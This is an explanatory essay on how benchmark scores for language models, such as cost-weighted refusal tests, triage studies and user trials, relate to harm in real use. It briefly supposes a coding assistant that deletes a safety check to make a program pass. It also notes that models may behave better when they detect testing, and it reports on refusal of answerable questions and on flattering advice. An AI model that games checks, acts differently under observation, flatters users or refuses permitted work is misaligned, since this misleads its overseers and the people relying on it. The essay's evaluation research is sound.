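GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 61 percent for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower utility score because it answered many more questions that had no answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score of all 20 models, even though it refused to answer more than a fifth of the answerable questions.

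Across the 20 models, the utility score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the share of unanswerable questions a model refused, but only 0.18 with accuracy on answerable ones. This is partly due to the test's design, in which half the questions should be refused and wrong answers are penalized, on average, more than twice as heavily as needless refusals. By a rough estimate from the published figures, a model that refused all 15,000 questions would score about 0.74, close to GPT-5's score.

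Setting a separate cost for each question seems to matter less. If every error had the average cost of 5.1, the ranking would correlate at about 0.95 with the published one. GPT-5.6 Sol would move the most, falling from 14th to 19th, so its errors probably had lower costs than average. Most of the difference between utility and accuracy therefore comes from penalising errors at all and rewarding correct refusals.

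Extra reasoning before answering made all four models tested more accurate, but also more willing to answer questions they should have refused.

| Model | Right answers (%), without and with reasoning | Correct refusals (%), without and with reasoning | Utility score, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3, 76.6 | 78.5, 62.5 | 0.699, 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8, 75.9 | 85.6, 68.4 | 0.727, 0.729 |
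| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8, 75.1 | 84.9, 76.4 | 0.768, 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5, 73.7 | 82.1, 57.6 | 0.748, 0.691 |

### Can models apply the threshold themselves?

UtilityBench doesn't give models the cost of an error, so they have to estimate both L and their own chance of being right. Lei and colleagues asked four models to consider the consequences of a wrong answer before responding. Three scored lower than when they were told to answer only if they had enough information and were confident.

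Telling models the penalty doesn't help much either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. The models refused to answer about equally often whatever the penalty. The researchers then decided for the models by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models, but they were so overconfident that all ten still did worse than if they had refused every question.

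A model can refuse often without following the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised refusals from 20 to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the refusal rate by less than a percentage point. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study refused more often as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that always refuses.

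Training can change this behaviour. In one example from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), training with a penalty for errors cut a model's wrong answers from 48 to 8 percent and raised its refusals from 0 to 70 percent.

Developers can also leave the decision to a separate program, but the program needs an accurate estimate of p. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and used them on a harder set with a threshold of 0.75, the results were worse than refusing every question. In medical triage, *ELICITED* (2026) found that most models were at least as confident when they badly underestimated how urgently a patient needed care as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were exceptions.

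### Errors that nothing else can offset

UtilityBench adds up gains and losses, so 100 right answers to trivial questions can make up for one disastrous error. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a score that prevents this within a single air traffic instruction. They asked eight models to pick out the important parts of 500 instructions from controllers to pilots. They weighted each part according to how severe 40 controllers considered a mistake in it to be. The aircraft's callsign and altitude each have a weight of 1, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" has 0.5, and the name of the next controller has 0.2.

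Suppose an instruction contains a callsign, an altitude and a condition, and the model gets only the altitude wrong. The altitude has 40 percent of the total weight, so an ordinary weighted average gives 0.6. Chang and colleagues use a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together instead of adding them. Each correct part counts as 1 and each missed part as 0.00001, so the score is:

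0.00001^(share of the weight missed)

Missing the altitude reduces the score to 0.01, and missing only the condition reduces it to 0.1. This kind of score is called non-compensatory because getting the other parts right can't make up for a serious mistake.

| Model | Unweighted score (F1) | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 |
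| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash overtakes GPT-5.1 on both weighted scores, so the change in order doesn't depend on the geometric mean. But the geometric score agreed best with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs, with a correlation of 0.68, against 0.59 for the weighted average and 0.44 for the unweighted score.

The researchers then average the scores over all instructions, which again lets correct answers compensate for wrong ones. A model that gets 99 instructions exactly right and one altitude wrong still scores about 0.99.

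### Triage in Nigerian clinics

In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) show how much a safety score can depend on which errors it counts. Their test has 200 invented patients, based on statistics from 19 Nigerian health centres. For each patient, a model chooses between treatment at the centre, same-day referral to a hospital and immediate referral. Half the patients have emergencies that need immediate referral.

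Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, never chose to treat an emergency at the centre, so it scored 100 percent on a measure that counts only this mistake. But it referred only 23 of the 100 emergencies immediately and chose the less urgent referral for the other 77. For patients with meningitis or sepsis, such a delay could be fatal.

Gabriel and Olawuyi also assigned a cost to each kind of error and compared three models under different sets of costs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest cost of the three when missed emergencies carried a very high cost, although sending everyone to hospital immediately had an even lower one. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest cost when unnecessary referrals carried a high cost.

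For a third, balanced set of costs, the researchers report that Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest cost per patient, at 1.86, compared with 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't match the researchers' own error counts, which imply 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers, who work for a company that provides AI triage, describe the costs as illustrative.

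### Adding up costs or setting limits

A health service could instead set a hard limit, such as requiring a model to refer at least 95 percent of emergencies immediately. Llama 3.1 8B would then fail no matter how bad unnecessary referrals are judged to be. A limit is also easier to agree on than a weight for every type of error, because nobody has to decide how many unnecessary hospital trips are as bad as one untreated case of meningitis.

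But a model that sends everyone to hospital would pass if the limit were the only test. Unnecessary referrals use beds and staff that other patients need, and reducing one kind of error often increases the other. *CRS-Triage* (2026) found that a higher training penalty for underestimating urgency made this error less common but led the model to overestimate urgency more often.

The two approaches work well together. A buyer can first exclude models that break the limit, then choose the remaining model with the lowest total cost. The model of the Milan grid also combined them, with a fixed limit on imports and a price for load shedding.

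Checking that a model meets a strict limit on its error rate requires a large test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 immediately referred all 100 emergencies, but a model that misses 3 percent of emergencies would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Showing with similar confidence that a model misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 emergencies without a miss.

### How reliable are the costs?

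Language models supplied nearly all the judgements behind the costs in UtilityBench. To check these judgements, Lei and colleagues asked 25 graduate students to compare 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The students' and models' rankings had a correlation of 0.71, so they broadly agreed on which errors are worse, but the students were not necessarily experts in medicine or law. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, instead relies on 12,747 expert annotations, which are probably a better basis for judging severity but far more expensive.

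Agreement on the order doesn't show that the sizes are right. If one question has an L ten times as large as another's, judges comparing the two would choose the first as more harmful roughly ten times as often as the second, but the harm isn't necessarily ten times as great. Almost everyone would agree that losing €101 is worse than losing €100, so this method could give the two losses very different costs. The answer threshold depends on the sizes, so errors in them matter even if the order is correct.

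The cost of a needless refusal, R, is also uncertain. Lei and colleagues recalculated the ranking with R between 0 and 64. The ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, but changed noticeably from 8 and substantially from 16. Cautious models did best when R was low, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose in the ranking as R increased. If every wrong answer had the average cost, GPT-5.6 Sol would overtake Gemini 3.6 Flash in average utility once R exceeded about 10.

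A single R is hard to defend for medical questions, where saying too little can be as dangerous as saying something wrong. In *First, do NOHARM*, omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) also found that leaving out needed help did more harm on average than giving harmful advice, including in the models with the most safety training. An omission isn't always a refusal, but both can leave a patient without necessary care. When L is 14.56, raising R from 2 to 10 lowers the answer threshold from 0.81 to 0.29.

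All these costs are also hypothetical, since nobody observed what users did with the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the question about the woman with trembling hands by recommending propranolol. If she asks a doctor for a prescription and the doctor examines her first, the mistake may do her no harm. If she has asthma and takes tablets she already has at home, they could be dangerous. UtilityBench assigns a cost of 14.56 in both cases, because it scores the answer before anyone has acted on it.

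## What output scores can and cannot show about deployed systems

The dispatch experiments suggest an argument against relying on output scores, as most alignment evaluations do:

1. Developers and their customers use evaluation results to decide which AI systems to release and how to use them.
2. The harm a system does depends on what people and other systems do with its outputs.
3. Output scores weight errors differently from the harm the errors cause.
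4. A system with a better output score can therefore have worse consequences.

### Do evaluations change decisions?

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) note in *ChatBench* that OpenAI, Google and Meta had reported results for all their language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It is harder to tell whether such a score ever stops a release. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, discuss the objection that companies already judge their products by usage data and by testing versions on customers. They also cite research in which people deciding whether to use a language model at work thought less about its capabilities than about who would make the final decision and who would be accountable. Output scores are probably one of several influences on decisions to release or use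 a model.

An evaluation is in effect a forecast of whether a release will cause harm, so the cost-loss model applies to it. Under that model, a score that changes no decision has no value in Murphy's sense, however accurate it is.

Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. Releasing a harmless model brings a $10 million benefit, releasing a harmful one causes a loss, and holding a model back costs nothing. Test A fails 80 percent of harmful models and 10 percent of harmless ones. Test B fails 95 percent of harmful models and 30 percent of harmless ones. Test A is right 88 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for test B. The table shows the average net benefit, in millions of dollars, if the developer makes the best decision after seeing the test result.

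| Loss from a harmful release | No test | Test A | Test B | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

If the loss is $2 million, the developer should release even a model that fails, so neither test has any value. If it is $300 million, the developer should hold back even a model that passes test A. Test A is useful only for losses between $5 million and $180 million, and above about $53 million the less accurate test B is worth more than test A.

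The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a harmful release costs the public $60 million but the developer only $2 million, a developer that counts only its own losses will release the model whatever the tests find.

### One model in different products

An output score usually describes a model on its own, but people use products built around models. Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as

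B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the trained model, S is the scaffolding around it, such as instructions, memory, search tools and the user interface, and C is the context, including the users, the task and any human oversight. They imagine two medical products that use the same model. One answers a question about combining drugs straight away, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medication and allergies. No test of the model alone can tell the two products apart.

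Evidence about alignment can be sorted into four levels. Model-level evidence concerns a model's training, and response-level evidence comes from grading its outputs to fixed prompts. Interaction-level evidence covers the model's behavior in a conversation, such as whether its replies include questions about missing details. Deployment-level evidence covers a whole system in use, including its rules and human supervisors.

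In a study by Vishwarupe and colleagues, two trained coders rated 16 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight features of interaction and deployment. None measured whether a response helps the user check it, for example by giving sources or stating uncertainty. Only τ-bench scored above 0 for measuring whether users can steer how the model works, and it scored 1. The researchers acknowledge that a different list of features would have revealed different gaps.

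They then tried four system prompts on three models with 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, producing 180 transcripts. One prompt told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. Raters who did not know which prompt the model had received scored how well each response helped the user check it. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, for the 12 questions that left out important details.

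| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for details first | Agree a plan first | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The prompt about checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score to the maximum and made no difference to GPT-4o's. Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot. Each average covers only 12 responses, so Llama 4 Scout's differences could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.7's increase is too large for that. The ranking therefore depends on the scaffolding as well as the model.

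These are still output scores, because the raters graded text and no users took part. The experiment does not show whether users would have checked more answers or made better decisions. A developer can deal with much of the problem by testing the finished product, including its scaffolding, but it is harder to include users in the test.

### What happens when people use the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports one of the largest trials with users, for which Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults in 2024. Participants worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a student develops a very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned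 them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

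| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition (%) | Model mentioned one in conversation (%) | Relevant conditions in the user's answer (average, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Information was lost at two points. Users often left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Among the conditions users chose, the share was only slightly higher, at 38.7 percent.

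The models' exam scores were little help in predicting how poorly users would do with them. The researchers tested the models on questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on these questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

The participants imagined having their symptoms, and the models are now old. But one of the researchers writes in a Gavi article, *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

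Working with a model has helped other people a great deal. For ChatBench, Chang, Anderson and Hofman had people answer 396 questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data and estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People's accuracy rose even on questions the model could not answer alone.

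Part of the contrast with the medical trial may arise because its control group could search the internet, whereas the people in ChatBench were supposed to work without outside help before they got the chatbot. ChatBench users also had a complete question in front of them, while a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention.

ChatBench also contradicts Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposed rule that evidence from one level sets an upper bound for claims about higher levels. Llama answered only 39 percent of the questions correctly by itself. People scored 55.5 percent without help and significantly more with Llama, so their score with the model was far above the model's own.

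*First, do NOHARM* includes a randomised study in which 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The model improved their plans, but the plans still scored lower than those many models produced alone. The physicians had often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice.

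Output scores can also overstate danger. High scores on biology benchmarks had raised fears that novices could use some models to make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that represent part of this work. Of those with access to the models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

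By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Physical work may require skills that a chatbot can't easily teach, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

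### Do scores weight errors differently from harm?

Output scores that count every mistake equally can favor a system that makes more of the most serious mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot gave 112 responses, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right level 62.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 45.5 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4 missed two of the 28 emergencies, while GPT-5 missed none.

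In the less urgent cases, GPT-5 made 61 errors and Claude Sonnet 4 made 40. If these errors all cost the same, GPT-5 is the better choice when a missed emergency costs more than 10.5 times as much as one of them. But Claude Sonnet 4's two missed emergencies are weak evidence that it is more likely to miss one, because if the two chatbots were equally likely to do so, the same chatbot would make both misses about half the time.

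Benchmarks that give each error its own penalty, such as UtilityBench, reduce the mismatch but can't remove it, because the same answer may harm one user and not another. The interface matters too. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw fixed advice from an AI that they couldn't discuss with it. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those working alone. In ChatBench, where people could argue with the chatbot, they often overcame its mistakes. The tasks were different, so the interface may not explain all of the difference in results.

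A test's format can also cause errors that would not occur in use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five models scored 63.6 percent on health triage in a restricted format and 70.1 percent in a more natural one. In one version of the restricted format, the model had to choose a single letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

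### Can a better score lead to worse results?

Suppose an old model gets 20 percent of answers wrong, but its mistakes are obvious and users catch three quarters of them, so they act on wrong answers 5 percent of the time. A new model gets only 10 percent wrong, but its mistakes are plausible and users catch one fifth of them, so they act on wrong answers 8 percent of the time.

*First, do NOHARM* warns of automation bias, in which people stop checking a system because it is usually right. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which a more capable AI made a team perform worse. The paper proves that a fully rational user with the AI's help would do at least as well as the user or the AI alone. So when a team does worse, the cause must be how people combine the AI's evidence with their own, for example by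 counting the same evidence twice.

The trials with language models provide weaker support. In ChatBench, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when the models answered alone. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbot from the start and 5 points when they first tried the question themselves, but it did not reverse. A model's accuracy on a question also predicted its users' accuracy poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.45. In the medical trial, the order of the three models changed between the stages in the table, but the differences in users' answers were too small to establish a reversal.

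The argument therefore shows that a better score can lead to worse consequences, but not how often it does. Researchers have repeatedly measured such cases for grids. For deployed language models, the clearest finding so far is that a large difference in scores may make only a small difference to users.

### Where the comparison with dispatch breaks down

Most costs on a power grid, apart from load shedding, have a market price, but the harm from bad medical advice does not. *First, do NOHARM* weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24, but the researchers chose these numbers largely because they made the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The doctors who rated the harms also considered only the patient, not the cost to the health system.

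For other uses, people may not agree on what counts as harm. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments in which flattering advice from chatbots reduced people's intentions to help or make up with others. Someone would have to weigh this effect against the comfort the advice gave.

Replaying past demand through a simulated grid works because the forecast hardly affects demand. Researchers can't replay a recorded conversation with a different model, since the user would have replied differently. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their participants with language models that played the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people. Their results for each scenario did not predict how often real people named a relevant condition, and only weakly predicted how often they chose the right action.

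Grid operators make schedules every day, so they soon see whether a new forecast lowers their costs, but the worst harms from AI may be very rare. If a chatbot gives fatal advice in one conversation in a million, a trial with 1,800 conversations has less than a 0.2 percent chance of including one. The release example also requires an estimate of how many harmful models a test would catch, which is hard to make because it takes a collection of models already known to be harmful. The product also changes after testing. After researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, the company told Pulse that it continuously updates the model.

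Outcomes can take months or years to appear, and many things besides the system's output affect them. If people who ask a chatbot about their relationships later separate more often than those who don't, the advice may have caused this, or people with troubled relationships may be more likely to ask. A randomized trial can distinguish between these explanations, but only if it follows people for long enough.

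Dispatch researchers can measure regret, but for most conversations nobody knows what the best response would have led to. Value is easier to measure because it requires only a stated alternative. *First, do NOHARM* compares the models with doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, while the models risked it in 2.9 to 24.6 percent. By this standard every model was an improvement, including those that made many serious mistakes. The same models might look dangerous compared with a specialist available the same day.

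These differences make the dispatch results a poor guide to the size of the problem in AI. They also limit the remedy, since nobody has the cost function needed to train a chatbot directly on the cost of its users' decisions.

### Why output and behaviour tests are still necessary

Developers can use output tests to find dangers before anyone is harmed. A developer who suspects that a model will help people make weapons can ask it for instructions and read the answer. Waiting to observe the consequences would be indefensible. Output tests are fast and repeatable, and their results can be compared between companies, as Vishwarupe and colleagues accept.

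Output scores can also reveal a harmful tendency that has not yet caused harm. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes a safety check when it can't make a program pass. Reviewers have caught every case, so the measured cost is close to zero, and an evaluation based only on cost would rate the assistant highly. If the company later stops reviewing its code, the same behaviour could be disastrous. The measured cost depends on the reviewers as well as the assistant, so output scores are useful for judging what the assistant might do without review. A forecasting model that fails only in extreme cold poses a similar risk after several mild winters.

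A behaviour test can also miss problems, because testers have to think of the right situations and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. But unlike a record of past costs, a test can include situations that have not yet happened.

Output tests also help explain a disappointing trial. In the medical study, the models could identify the conditions when they had all the facts, so better exam performance would probably not have helped much. Getting more information from users and making the best suggestion easier to recognise would more likely help.

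### Simulations, user trials and monitoring

A developer can come closer to measuring consequences by running an AI agent in a simulated environment and scoring the end state. In a simulated shop, for example, the test would check whether the right customer received the right refund. An agent that politely promised a refund but never issued it would get no credit. The developer can repeat the test thousands of times, deliberately include rare situations, and reset the shop after each run.

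Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes running a system through many simulated futures and, before comparing average benefits, setting limits on the probability of an unacceptable outcome and on the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent. This would expose a system that does well on average but occasionally causes a disaster. Duffey calls any alignment evaluation without such simulations "incomplete by definition", which goes too far, because a simulation will never produce an accident that its designers left out.

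Simulated users are a particular weakness, as the artificial patients showed, but real data can improve them. Chang, Anderson and Hofman trained a simulated user on some of their recorded conversations, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions by 22 to 26 percentage points. Developers could run a small trial with real users and use the results to improve a larger simulation, although a simulated user trained on quiz questions may not behave like a worried patient.

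User trials measure the step that output scores leave out, and they need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, although designing the scenarios and running the study cost more. The delay before publication is a bigger problem. They finished collecting data in October 2024, but a journal didn't publish the results until February 2026, when developers had already released much stronger models. A company that runs its own trial can act on the results without waiting for publication.

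John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, told Advisory Board (2026) that developers should test systems like ChatGPT Health in controlled trials before releasing them, to make sure the benefits outweigh the harms. Such trials are well suited to finding common errors but are too small to find very rare ones. Researchers also can't let participants come to serious harm, so they often have to use invented cases.

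Monitoring after release covers real users and their problems, and it is the only one of these methods likely to reveal harms that nobody anticipated. But it finds those harms only after they have happened, and many users never report them. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that the figures companies usually track, such as clicks and completed tasks, measure the company's goals better than the user's. For example, a company may record a success when a patient gets a quick, reassuring answer that is wrong.

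When an organisation's staff work with an AI system, monitoring their results also doesn't show how well the staff or the AI would do alone. The organisation should keep this arrangement only if the team does better than both, so *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes repeating a random sample of tasks without the AI and another sample without the person. If a task had a one in five chance of being sampled, its result counts five times, which keeps the estimate correct on average. The organisation can save money by sampling tasks more often when their results are hard to predict and less often when they are expensive to repeat.

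Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. A hospital that compared only its clinicians' results with and without AI would have kept them working with AI each time, without learning that the AI alone scored higher. Before replacing its clinicians, though, the hospital would need to know what happened to the patients, including those whose clinicians had caught a dangerous mistake by the AI.
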